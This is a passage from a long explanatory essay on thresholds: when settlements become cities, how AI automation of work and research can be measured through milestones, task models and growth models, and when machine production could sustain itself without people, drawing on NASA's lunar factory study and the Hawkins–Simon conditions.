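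Nebelivka is more than twice the size of the second limit, but there is no evidence of writing there, and its excavators don't think it belonged to a state. Fletcher allows for settlements that pass his limits by spreading out at low density. He may be right, but then area alone doesn't determine when a settlement has to change. Gaydarska complains that the model leaves the large Trypillia sites as unexplained exceptions. A limit with exceptions can still be a useful generalisation about how settlements grow, but unlike a reproduction factor of one, it doesn't mark a point where the outcome has to change.

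### Food from outside

A settlement might also become a different kind of place when it can no longer feed itself. Suppose that farmers will walk at most 5 kilometres to their fields, and that it takes one hectare to feed each person. The land within reach is a circle of

π × 5² ≈ 78.5 square kilometres

This area is 7,850 hectares, so it can feed about 7,850 people. If the settlement grows beyond that, someone has to bring in food from further away, which requires transport and a way to get distant farmers to give up their grain. Taxes and markets both do this, so crossing the limit could lead to several of the features on Childe's list.

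This threshold exists in the world, because people go hungry if they exceed it and no food arrives. But its position varies. If irrigation made a fifth of a hectare enough for each person, the same circle would feed 39,000 people. Nebelivka may have had 10,000 inhabitants, who at one hectare each would have needed fields up to 5.6 kilometres away. They may have had the land to themselves, since a survey found no other settlement of the period within 5 kilometres, and the nearest known one was 12 kilometres away.

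The point at which a settlement comes to depend on outside food also doesn't match the use of the word "city". A mining camp of 50 people may import all of its food, while the "agrotowns" of southern Italy were large, crowded settlements whose residents walked out to their fields every day. Whether a settlement depends on outside food is still useful to know, particularly in a siege.

### What grows with population

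If modern cities had crossed a threshold on their way up, one might expect to see it in their statistics. In *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities* (2007), Luís Bettencourt and colleagues compared cities of different sizes within the same country. They found that many quantities fit the formula

Y = Y₀ × N^β

Here Y is the city's total of some quantity, such as wages, N is its population, and Y₀ is a constant. If the exponent β is one, the total grows in proportion to the population. If β is above one, larger cities have more per person. Doubling the population multiplies the amount per person by 2^(β−1), which gives the last column below.

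| Quantity | β | Change per person when population doubles |
|---|---|---|
| New patents (United States) | 1.27 | +21% |
| Serious crimes (United States) | 1.16 | +12% |
| Total wages (United States) | 1.12 | +9% |
| Homes (United States) | 1.00 | none |
| Road surface (Germany) | 0.83 | −11% |
| Petrol stations (United States) | 0.77 | −15% |

Under this formula, doubling has the same effect whether a city grows from 50,000 to 100,000 or from 5 million to 10 million. The difference between a small city and a huge one is large, but it accumulates smoothly. When a settlement of 40,212 people gains one more, wages per person rise by about 0.0003%.

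The researchers studied places that officials already counted as cities, so a threshold between villages and cities might lie below the range of their data. *Settlement Scaling in Middle-Range Societies* (2017), by Scott Ortman and Grant Coffey, partly fills this gap. It reports similar relationships in societies without cities, including Pueblo villages in the American Southwest. If the same patterns hold among villages and among cities, they give us no reason to draw a line between the two.

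The exponents also depend on where one draws the edge of each city. In *Constructing Cities, Deconstructing Scaling Laws* (2015), Elsa Arcaute and colleagues tested many boundaries for cities in England and Wales, based on population density and commuting. Most quantities grew roughly in proportion to population whatever the boundary, but the exponents for the others varied considerably with it. In *Diverse Cities or the Systematic Paradox of Urban Scaling Laws* (2017), Clémentine Cottineau and colleagues tried about 5,000 definitions of French cities. The same quantity could grow faster or slower than population, depending on the definition. Researchers have to choose boundaries before they can calculate these exponents, so they can't simply use the exponents to discover what a city is.

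### The United Nations draws a line

The United Nations used to estimate the world's urban population by adding up national figures, although each country had its own definition of "urban". Wilmoth (2025), in *Launch of World Urbanization Prospects 2025*, mentions minimum populations ranging from 200 to 50,000. In India, a settlement without the legal status of a town counts as urban if it has at least 5,000 inhabitants, a density of at least 400 per square kilometre, and at least 75% of its male workers outside agriculture (UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs, *World Urbanization Prospects 2025*, 2025).

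In 2020 the UN Statistical Commission endorsed a common method for international comparisons, the Degree of Urbanisation. According to UN DESA's *World Urbanization Prospects 2025 Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the method divides land into squares of one square kilometre. A city is a group of adjoining squares with at least 1,500 inhabitants per square kilometre and at least 50,000 inhabitants in total. For towns and "semi-dense areas", such as suburbs, the minimums are 300 per square kilometre and 5,000 in total.

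The choice of definition makes an enormous difference to the share of people who live in urban places:

| What counts as urban | 1950 | 2025 | 2050 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities only | 20% | 45% | 48% |
| Cities and dense towns | 43% | 58% | 61% |
| Whatever each country calls urban | 29% | 58% | 67% |
| Cities, all towns and semi-dense areas | 60% | 81% | 83% |

In earlier reports, the UN said that most of humanity had become urban in 2007, based on national definitions of "urban". If only cities count, most people still don't live in urban places and won't by 2050. If all towns and semi-dense areas count, most people already lived in urban places in 1950. Some of these definitions give the change a fairly definite date, but we can't tell from the history of settlement which definition to use.

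The two figures of 58% for 2025 are also less alike than they look. Wilmoth notes that countries in Europe and the Americas typically classify towns as urban, while many in Asia and Africa classify them as rural. He adds that the old and new methods generally agree about large cities and sparsely populated countryside but disagree about the places in between, as one would expect with a vague word like "urban" that has clear cases at both ends.

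Under national definitions, countries with a larger urban share tend to be richer. UN DESA reports that this link is far less evident for the share of people living in cities under the new method. Part of the original pattern may therefore come from how richer countries classify their towns.

Boundaries can matter as much as minimum sizes. In the UN's 2018 figures, Tokyo was the largest city in the world and Jakarta was 30th. In the 2025 figures, Jakarta is first, with almost 42 million people. Its rank rose because of a change in method rather than growth. The UN now counts the continuous built-up area, much of which lies outside the official city.

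The method can also make a single resident decisive. Two dense districts of 45,000 people each, joined only by one square with exactly 1,500 inhabitants, would make a city of 91,500. If one person moved out of the connecting square, its density would fall below the minimum and the city would become two towns, even though neither district had changed. UN DESA reports that 421 places that were cities in 2015 had lost enough people by 2025 to no longer qualify. The count is useful, but it doesn't mean that life in those places changed in kind when they crossed the line.

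### Cities by charter

Some governments make a place a city by declaring it one. In the United Kingdom, the monarch grants city status in a document called letters patent, so the change has an exact date. The title brings no extra powers or money, and it depends little on population. In 2022 Stanley, the capital of the Falkland Islands, became a city with about 2,500 inhabitants, while Reading, in southern England, applied in the same competition with about 174,000 and was rejected.

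A place can lose city status just as abruptly. Rochester, in Kent, ceased to be a city in 1998, when a reorganisation abolished its council and the new authority neglected to appoint trustees to preserve the title. It had crossed a sharp threshold with no other consequences, and local officials apparently didn't notice until 2002.

Charters once had more effect on people's lives. In medieval Europe, rulers decided which towns received one, and a charter could give a town its own court, the right to hold a market, and personal freedom for serfs who had lived there for a year and a day.

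Legal status can also outlast the conditions that justified it. Japanese law normally requires a town to have at least 50,000 inhabitants to become a city, but a city that shrinks can keep the title. Utashinai, a former coal-mining centre in Hokkaido, became a city in 1958 and still is one, with fewer than 3,000 people. Under the UN's method, it would have stopped counting as a city long ago.

### When Manchester became a city

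Some changes in the history of Manchester, in northern England, can be dated and others can't. A local survey counted about 22,000 people in 1773–74, and the first national census counted about 70,000 in 1801. The town must have passed 50,000 between those counts, but no one recorded when. The railway to Liverpool opened in 1830. Manchester elected its first members of Parliament under the reformed system in 1832, gained a borough council in 1838, and received its own bishop in 1847. Queen Victoria made it a city in 1853, when it already had more than 300,000 inhabitants.

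Someone who asks when Manchester became a city may want one of several dates. A lawyer will say 1853. A historian of government might choose 1838, because the town could then elect a council to deal with its streets and police. A historian of trade might choose the opening of the railway, which made it much easier to bring in cotton and send out cloth. If none of these answers satisfies the person asking, more research into the 19th century probably won't help, because they haven't said which change they mean.

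None of these events completed the process either. Manchester had over 700,000 inhabitants by 1911, partly because it had extended its boundaries. Population and influence have no maximum, so even Jakarta, with 42 million people, hasn't finished becoming a city in the way that an abandoned town has finished emptying.

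## From partly to fully automated work

Automation, unlike urban growth, seems to have an endpoint, because people's share of the work can't fall below zero. But there are several ways to measure this share, and a workplace can be close to the endpoint on one measure and far from it on another.

### One factory, three measures

Suppose a biscuit factory once employed 100 people, who did 20 tasks and worked a total of 4,000 hours a week. Machines now do 18 of those tasks, and the factory makes as many biscuits as before. Of the 30 people left, 5 clear jams in the machinery and 25 decorate biscuits by hand. Together they work 1,200 hours a week.

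Machines therefore do 90% of the tasks and have taken on 70% of the hours. But the factory isn't automated at all by the removal test, which judges automation by how much output falls when people do no work. If everyone stayed at home, the machines would jam within a day and production would stop.

The manager then buys a machine that clears the jams. Without people, the factory would now keep making plain biscuits, which sell for 20% less than decorated ones.

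| Measure | Before the new machine | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that machines do | 90% | 95% |
| Share of the original hours that machines have taken over | 70% | 75% |
| Share of output, by value, that remains without people | 0% | 80% |

The new machine replaced only five people, but without them the other machines had been useless.

All three measures depend on choices. The number of tasks depends on how someone divides up the work. If the manager had counted clearing each of 12 machines as a separate task, the factory would have started with 31 tasks, and machines would have done only 58% of them before the purchase. New tasks also appear as old ones vanish. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), a review of economic models, Trammell and Korinek give web development as an example and warn that anyone who extrapolates from a fixed list of tasks may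 badly underestimate how much work is left to automate.

The total hours staff work depend on how much the factory produces. If it tripled both its production and its workforce of 30, its staff would work 3,600 hours a week, almost as many as before automation, although each biscuit would still take 70% less working time than it did then. The result of the removal test depends on how long people stay away, since even the old machines would have run for a few hours before jamming.

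AI performance is easiest to measure on separate tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* (2026) discusses GDPval, a set of realistic job tasks that OpenAI developed with hundreds of experts. Shortly after GDPval's release, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted. One possible reason, suggested by the biscuit factory, is that a system can match experts on most of the tasks in a job and still be unable to do the job without them.

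### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, a 2026 post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra uses the removal test to define three milestones. Write Y(H, M) for what people and machines produce together, Y(0, M) for what the machines produce without people, and Y(H, 0) for what people produce without the machines. Her milestones are then:

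- Adequacy: Y(0, M) > 0
- Parity: Y(0, M) > Y(H, 0)
- Supremacy: Y(0, M) > Y(H, M)

If the machines help people at all, Y(H, M) is at least as large as Y(H, 0). A sector that has reached supremacy has therefore also reached parity, and a sector that has reached parity has also reached adequacy.

Cotra thinks no major sector of the economy has ever reached adequacy. If nobody could do any farm work, the combine harvesters would stand idle and people would starve, just as they would have in the year 1000. If farmers lost their machines instead, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because most of the output depends on having both people and machines.

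The following figures show how an imaginary research laboratory might reach the milestones. Each figure represents progress per year, and M stands for the laboratory's AI systems.

| Year | People alone | AI alone | Together | Change if people leave | Milestone reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 15 | −100% | none |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 20 | −95% | adequacy |
| 3 | 10 | 12 | 40 | −70% | parity |
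| 4 | 10 | 80 | 100 | −20% | none |
| 5 | 10 | 310 | 300 | +3% | supremacy |

At parity in year 3, the laboratory would still lose 70% of its progress without the people. Parity means only that it would lose more, 75%, without the AI systems.

Cotra describes supremacy as the point at which people are no longer worth the overhead or the food they eat. The comparison only makes sense for a given budget, because people cost money and take time to deal with. If they didn't, supremacy would be impossible, since people who couldn't help could sit still and output would be no lower than without them. Her example is chess, where a person who works with a computer can do no better than defer to it on every move.

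Adequacy is the point at which output without people rises above zero. The word has a minimum standard, as "bent" does, so any amount of output is enough. Parity and supremacy are the points at which one quantity overtakes another. Once people have agreed on how to measure output, they don't have to choose a number for any of the three. But output doesn't have to jump when one quantity overtakes another. Just before parity, AI systems alone achieve slightly less than people alone, and just after it they achieve slightly more. An owner who cares only about output should dismiss his staff once he reaches supremacy, although he gains almost nothing by doing so at that point.

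Cotra had earlier defined "full automation of AI R&D" (research and development) differently. She asked whether the leading AI company would lose less than 25% of its rate of progress if it fired all of its technical staff, or in symbols:

Y(0, M) > 0.75 × Y(H, M)

Cotra chose this limit and calls it "pretty arbitrary". Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a post about software engineering, uses a limit of about 5% for the same phrase. The imaginary laboratory in year 4 meets Cotra's limit but not Redwood Research's. The biscuit factory also meets Cotra's limit after its last purchase, although it still employs 25 people.

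Cotra describes her limit as somewhat beyond parity. This holds if the company would lose at least 25% of its progress without the AI systems, because Y(H, 0) is then at most 0.75 × Y(H, M). She also warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the time they expect it to take.

### Why adequacy could pass unnoticed

Adequacy doesn't depend on an arbitrary percentage, but it may be the hardest of these points to observe. No company would hand its research over to AI systems that could barely make progress, because its own staff would do far better. So when AI systems first become able to make progress without people, no company would be running them that way. A short trial might not reveal this point either, because progress that takes years to become visible would look like none after a month.

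Cotra thinks that without people, today's AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks by themselves, would get stuck and research would stop within weeks. But she isn't sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might advance the field a little over several years. She wouldn't be "totally shocked" if agents had already reached adequacy.

The builders of Chicago Pile-1 could watch a quantity fall towards zero as they approached the critical layer. Output produced without people gives no such warning, because it stays at zero until the milestone. Researchers can instead look for indirect signs, such as the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. The research organisation METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a system succeeds half of the time. Import AI (2026) gives this length as 4 minutes for the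 best system of 2023 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports METR's finding that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, could manage tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR could measure.

These figures don't show how close the systems are to being adequate. If a project needs ten such tasks in a row, each with a 50% chance of success, and nobody repairs a failure, the chance of completing all ten is (½)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Agents that can find and correct their own mistakes would do much better, but a test of separate tasks may not show whether an agent can do this.

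Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy in the next couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. According to Redwood Research, her median dates are early 2030 for research parity and mid-2032 for parity in AI production, which includes chip factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. Redwood Research's own medians are early 2031 and late 2034, but its second milestone also requires parity at winning wars.

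The gap between two of these dates is a poor estimate of how long the change between them will take. Any milestone might be delayed by many years, and these possible delays add up, pushing back the median dates of later milestones. For example, Redwood Research's median dates for research parity and for AI that outperforms the best human experts are about 3.5 years apart. But if parity arrives before 2035, Redwood expects a median wait of only about 1.75 years.

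### The last tasks

The jam-clearing machine made such a difference because the factory couldn't produce anything without that task. More generally, suppose each unit of a product requires a fixed amount of every task and took one hour of human work before automation. Machines then take over a share s of this work, and there are always enough of them. Each unit now needs 1 − s hours of human work, so if the workers can all move to the remaining tasks, the same workforce can produce 1/(1 − s) times as much.

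| Share automated | Output compared with no automation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | no limit from human work |

The formula looks like the one for the total size of a chain reaction, but it comes from dividing a fixed number of hours, not from adding up generations. Going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies output by ten, as much as going from 0% to 90%. At 100%, the formula divides by zero. Output is then limited by machines, materials and energy instead of people.

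Real machines also take time. If they do their share s of the work f times as fast as people did, and the tasks are done one after another, the whole process becomes 1/(1 − s + s/f) times as fast. This is Amdahl's law. For example, machines that do 90% of the work ten times as fast make the whole process only about 5.3 times as fast.

Anthropic seems to have encountered this problem in its own work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human code review became the constraint as the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more of the code. Anthropic described this as an example of Amdahl's law.

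The last tasks matter less if doing more of one task can make up for doing less of another. Trammell and Korinek use a model in which total output is a kind of average over all tasks:

Y = (average of Yᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Yᵢ is the amount of task i that people or machines do, and ρ describes how easily tasks substitute for one another. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable, and as ρ becomes more negative, the model approaches fixed proportions. Trammell and Korinek assume a negative ρ, which makes every task essential. The table shows what happens at several values of ρ when machines can do 90% of the tasks. The last column is for a case in which people and machines had been doing equal amounts of every task before the people left.

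| How easily tasks substitute | Highest output with unlimited machines, compared with no automation | Output left without people |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (fixed proportions) | 10 times | 0% |
| With difficulty (ρ = −1) | 100 times | 0% |
| Easily (ρ = ½) | no limit | 81% |
| Perfectly (ρ = 1) | no limit | 90% |

So if machines can do 90% of the tasks, removing people could stop output entirely or reduce it by only a tenth. At ρ = ½, output would fall by 19%, which would meet Cotra's definition of full automation even though machines still couldn't do 10% of the tasks.

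A Redwood Research post estimates that AI agents did between 3 and 12 months' worth of useful work on two very large software projects whose results were easy to check. On a difficult AI research task, the agents made only about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days or slightly more than a week. They were bad at finding good ideas and deciding which ones to pursue. The post predicts that a company whose AI systems excelled only at easily checked work would speed up moderately and then run into other bottlenecks.

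However, in safety research, the author could often compensate for the agents' poor judgement by having them do a project much more thoroughly, with a lot of low-value extra work. The author also thinks that systems that did easily checked tasks a trillion times more cheaply than people, but were otherwise no better than today's, would still greatly accelerate AI research, perhaps through huge numbers of small experiments. This suggests that assuming fixed proportions is too pessimistic for AI research, although a few undisclosed tasks aren't enough to estimate a realistic value of ρ.

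### Partial and full automation in models of growth

Trammell and Korinek use the task model to explain why automation can continue for a very long time without speeding up economic growth. If machines take over 2% of the remaining human tasks each year, tasks must be done in fixed proportions, and machines are plentiful, then output grows by about 2% a year. The share of tasks left for people shrinks by the same fraction each year, so it never reaches zero. In this model, human labor always limits growth because the economy can accumulate machines but not workers.

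Growth changes much more if machines can do every task in production, including building more machines. In the simplest version of the model:

Y = A × K + B × L

K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A is roughly the number of new machines one machine can build in a year. Output now grows exponentially even if A stays constant, because machines build more machines. If A increases, the growth rate rises too. In both cases, workers' share of total income falls towards zero.

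Land and other natural resources would still slow this down. If output depends on a fixed amount of land, Trammell and Korinek find that the long-run growth rate is

g = a/(1 − α)

where a is the growth rate of technology and α is the share of income that goes to the inputs people can accumulate. Before full automation this is capital's share of about 33%, which makes g about 1.5 times a. After full automation, with land receiving 5% of income, α is 95% and g is 20 times a. If technology improves by 1% a year, growth would rise from about 1.5% to 20%.

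The change may come before machines can do every task. Suppose 100 workers do the tasks that machines can't. If machines can do 90% of all tasks, 900 machines are needed to do as much of each of their tasks as the workers do of each of theirs. If machines can do 99%, 9,900 are needed. When automation advances faster than people can build machines, some people have to do tasks that machines could do, and an extra machine is then as useful as an extra worker. Trammell and Korinek credit this point to Korinek and Suh (2024) and conclude that if the shortage lasts, the economy grows as it would under full automation.

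Korinek and Suh also calculated how wages might change, and found that they rise during partial automation and then fall. Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise a robust result, since each task that machines take over makes people's work on the remaining tasks more valuable. The later fall depends more on how the transition unfolds.

The effect of automating research alone is less certain. It depends on λ, which measures how much faster technology advances with more research effort, and β, which measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If machines do all the research and the population is constant, the growth rate of technology is proportional to

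A^(λ − β)

where A is now the level of technology. If λ/β is above one, each advance makes the next one come faster, and if it is below one, each makes the next one slower. One is therefore a special value here for much the same reason as it is for a reproduction factor. Trammell and Korinek report an estimate of about ⅓ for the economy as a whole, which suggests that automating research alone wouldn't sustain exponential growth. Estimates for particular fields are higher, with about 5 for semiconductors and more than 1 for AI software.

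The higher figures may be misleading. The semiconductor figure assumes that the industry gained nothing from progress elsewhere, and research may also depend on information that only real economic activity can supply. But even a temporary acceleration could matter a lot, because automated researchers could help build the machines that automate production.

### How much AI research is automated

The most detailed recent figures come from an index Anthropic introduced in September 2026 to measure how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

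Anthropic rated 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% at AL3 or above. It found no area in which Claude had reached AL5, where it would have to identify a problem and develop, test and deploy a solution by itself.

Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI. Outsiders may disagree with Anthropic's judgement of what counts as "most of a task", so it would be unwise to rely on the exact percentage.

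The index is closer to a share of tasks than to a removal test. It doesn't show that a quarter of Anthropic's research would continue if the staff stopped working, since AL4 work still needs a person to give the instruction and supervise. If none of the work can proceed without that supervision, output without people could be zero even with 100% of the work at AL4.

The rise from less than 1% to 26% could also look more sudden than the improvement behind it. Suppose that in February a quarter of all tasks had needed slightly too much human direction to count as AL4. A modest improvement by August would then have moved them all into AL4. Checking this would require knowing how much human direction each task needed in both months, not just its level.

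Other figures from the company show how small some human roles have become. According to Mint, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated system flagged about 100,000 records of their activity each week for further automated review, and people received about 50 of the most serious cases. The small size of a human role is little indication of how much people contribute, as with the five workers in the biscuit factory.

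### Whether AGI is a milestone

Much of the public debate has focused on a single milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In early 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 basically met this definition. Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence and argued that people should state clearer milestones.

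The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that clearer definitions won't help. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they argue that the effects of AI don't suddenly change at any level of capability, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give nobody a reason to act differently. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapons, whose builders could see at once that they had succeeded and whose use had immediate consequences.

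They consider three ways to define AGI and find a flaw in each. Tests of behaviour, such as exam questions, encourage companies to build systems that pass the tests without necessarily being useful. Definitions based on whether a system understands the world are hard to apply, because researchers can't easily observe understanding. Definitions based on economic effects, like OpenAI's, describe the state of the world and not just the AI system. For example, whether AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients.

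Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the effects of AI to spread over decades, as those of electricity did, because businesses must develop products, retrain staff and reorganise their work. They distinguish capability, which is what a system can do on a given task, from power, which is what people allow it to change in the world. In their view, greater capability doesn't by itself make people lose control.

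This is a strong argument against treating any single announcement or test score as a turning point, but a weaker one against Cotra's milestones, which concern the output of a whole sector and explicitly depend on how people use the machines. She also agrees that one of them could pass without anyone noticing. Slow diffusion doesn't rule out a threshold either, since an epidemic can start slowly and still have one.

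The more important disagreement is about how long the last human tasks will remain. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan suggests that the outside world limits the pace of AI development. A self-driving car has to encounter failures on real roads to learn from them, which takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects while it learns. But Cotra expects that automated research would produce AI systems that learn new skills, including physical ones, from far less data than today's systems need. If she is right, this limit would be much weaker. If skills such as running a chip factory can only be learned slowly and on the job, AI research could reach supremacy long before production reached adequacy.

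Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they could be wrong about one kind of discontinuity. AI systems might become so good at improving their successors that progress in AI methods accelerates without limit. They recommend early warning systems for this possibility. They add that AGI could arrive long before or long after such self-improvement, so a definition of AGI wouldn't provide the warning.

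## When production can sustain itself without people

Production is self-sustaining if it can maintain, replace and extend its own equipment indefinitely without human work. When the biscuit factory's staff stay at home, people elsewhere still mill its flour, run its power station and build its ovens. If they stopped work too, the flour would run out within days. Even with endless flour, the factory would stop when its last oven broke. To carry on, it would need machines that make ovens, machines that make those machines, and something to mine the ore for all of them.

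### Closure

This list of machines needn't go on forever, because a lathe can make parts for other lathes. Engineers measure how complete such a list is by closure. A productive system's closure is the share of what it needs to maintain and copy itself that it also produces.

In the summer of 1980, a NASA team studied what a self-copying factory on the Moon would need to achieve closure. The team's report, *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), describes a 100-ton "seed", very roughly what four Apollo missions could have delivered. Its robots would pave a site, dig up lunar soil, extract metals, make parts and assemble them into more machines under a roof of solar cells. The team assumed that after a year of setup, the seed could make its own weight in machinery every working year. If every copy did the same, there would be 512 factories after ten working years. The team called its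 figures crude estimates and presented the design only as a proof of principle.

The team distinguished three kinds of closure. A factory has matter closure if it can process materials in every way its own construction requires. It has energy closure if it can generate enough power, in the right form, to do this. It has information closure if it can control all the work itself. The lunar factory would lack information closure if engineers on Earth steered its robots by radio, even if it could build every part of itself.

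To copy itself, a factory also has to make enough of every part, and make them fast enough. A factory that contains 1,000 ball bearings can't copy itself if it can't make bearings, or if it can make only 800. It also fails if it needs 12 years to make a complete copy but wears out after 10. Each factory would then finish only about 83% of a successor, so its reproduction factor would be below one.

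Adding a machine to fill one gap can create others, since the new machine has parts of its own. The team reasoned that the list of parts ends only if making each part requires, on average, less than one new part that isn't already on the list. For example, if a design starts with 1,000 parts and each part on the list requires an average of half a new one, the complete list has 1,000/(1 − 0.5) = 2,000 parts. The same formula gives the size of a chain reaction, but here the designers want the chain to die out.

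The world's factories made the machines they contain, which is some evidence that complete closure is possible. The engineer Friedman makes this point about the United States in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004). Critics reply that such an economy includes people and would end if they stopped having children. Freitas and Merkle answer that an economy that makes all of its own structure counts as self-replicating even if people control it. They can define the term that way, but then the example proves only matter and energy closure. For information closure, they point to computer viruses, which copy themselves without help. This evidence seems weaker, because viruses depend on computers that people build and repair.

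No single machine would have to be able to copy itself. Freitas and Merkle contrast a self-copying machine with a factory of specialised machines that can't reproduce alone but can make all of one another's parts. The NASA team wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown".

Full closure doesn't mean isolation either. The lunar factory would take in sunlight and soil, which it could collect without help.

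### The last few per cent

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had estimated that factories there could reach 90–96% closure, although those factories weren't meant to copy themselves. Engineers called the remaining 4–10% "vitamin parts", after nutrients like vitamin C that people need in small amounts but can't make themselves. The lunar factory might import microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make.

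If closure by weight is c, each ton of output requires 1 − c tons of imports, so each imported ton supports 1/(1 − c) tons of output.

| Closure | Imports per 1,000 tons of output | Output per imported ton |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 tons | 10 tons |
| 96% | 40 tons | 25 tons |
| 99% | 10 tons | 100 tons |
| 99.9% | 1 ton | 1,000 tons |
| 100% | none | no limit from imports |

A factory owner who pays for rockets gains a lot from moving to 96%. Going from 99% to 100% saves only another 10 tons per 1,000, but it is the only step in the table that makes the factory independent. At 99%, if the parts it cannot make are essential, production stops once the stock of them runs out.

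The weight of the remaining parts is also a poor guide to how difficult they are to make. According to Freitas and Merkle, Friedman pointed out that making a few ounces of microchips takes many tons of equipment, so a young lunar factory would do better to import the chips. Freitas and Merkle put the ratio of equipment to chips at about 35,000 to one by weight.

The last few per cent can be hard to supply even for raw materials, because lunar soil contains very little of some elements. The NASA team calculated how much soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of its own machinery, using three lists of the elements it might contain.

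| List of elements | Soil needed per kg for complete closure |
|---|---|
| 18 elements, for the lunar factory | 45 kg |
| 28 elements, based on average consumption of non-fuel materials | 1,631 kg |
| 84 elements, based on US industry | 2,984 kg |

With any of these lists, the factory could reach more than 90% closure by processing between 2 and 14 kg. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90–95% and import the rest. If complete closure was necessary, the designers should use as few elements as possible and choose common ones.

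So a process can have a clear endpoint that nobody has a financial reason to reach. The same may be true of automating human work, if the last tasks are cheap for people to do and expensive to automate.

### Making more than it uses up

A system might be able to make everything it needs and still use things up faster than it makes them. Economists have an exact test for this. For an economy with only two products, machines and steel, it uses four numbers:

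| Used up | To make one machine | To make one ton of steel |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | a | b |
| Tons of steel | c | d |

The economy can produce a surplus of both if a and d are below one and

(1 − a)(1 − d) > bc

To see why, suppose the economy makes one machine. This directly uses up a machines, leaving 1 − a, and also uses up c tons of steel. Since making steel uses up steel, the economy has to make c/(1 − d) tons to replace those c tons, which uses up another bc/(1 − d) machines. The economy comes out ahead only if 1 − a is greater than bc/(1 − d), and multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives the test.

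Here are two economies that each make 100 machines and 100 tons of steel:

| | First economy | Second economy |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 |
| (1 − a)(1 − d) | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| bc | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Machines left over | 30 | 0 |
| Tons of steel left over | 30 | 0 |

The first economy uses up 70% of what it makes. If it puts everything back into production, it can make 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 times as much in the next round, so its reproduction factor is about 1.43. The second economy has a reproduction factor of exactly one. It can replace itself but can't grow, and it will shrink if steelmaking becomes slightly more wasteful, raising d from 0.6 to 0.61.

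Economists call this test the Hawkins–Simon conditions. Parys (2021), in *David Hawkins and the making of the Hawkins-Simon conditions*, recounts that the philosopher David Hawkins published an incorrect condition for an economy of this kind in 1948. Herbert Simon found a counterexample, and the two published the correct version in 1949. In a later book, Hawkins gave another form of the test, which Parys illustrates with coal. The system is viable if producing a ton of coal uses up less than a ton, counting the coal that went into the other inputs. By this measure, making a machine uses up 0.52 machines in the first economy and exactly one in the second.

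In an economy with more products, a similar condition has to hold for every group of them. Hawkins explained in a letter to Simon that each group must be able to meet at least its members' demands on one another. Checking the products one at a time isn't enough. In the second economy, making a machine uses up less than one machine, and making a ton of steel uses up less than a ton of steel, yet the two industries together have nothing left over, and the whole system is about to shrink.

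The simple test also assumes that each process makes only one product, which isn't true of, say, an oil refinery. Giorgi (2026) surveys proofs of the conditions and discusses how to extend them to processes that make several products. More importantly here, the four numbers leave out human work. If people repair the machines in the first economy, production will stop when they leave, despite the surplus. To apply the test to production without people, one would have to count repair as another product and require machines to supply it.

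### Copies that get worse

A system that makes a complete copy of itself may still die out if the copy is slightly worse than the original. The mathematician John von Neumann, who founded the theory of self-reproducing machines in the 1940s, suspected that machines below a minimum level of complexity could only make something simpler than themselves.

Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011), in *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems*, make this idea precise. They give each machine a "generation rank" that describes its ability to produce descendants. They prove that in most cases the rank falls from parent to offspring and can't recover, and that a machine can avoid this if and only if its rank reaches a certain threshold. From this they derive the minimum information needed to specify a machine whose descendants don't degenerate.

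One application of the theory is a simulated robot arm that assembles another arm from ready-made components. The copy counts as a success if each component is close enough to its proper place. Without correction, errors can grow from one generation to the next until an arm can no longer make a working copy. If each arm senses and corrects its errors, reproduction can continue.

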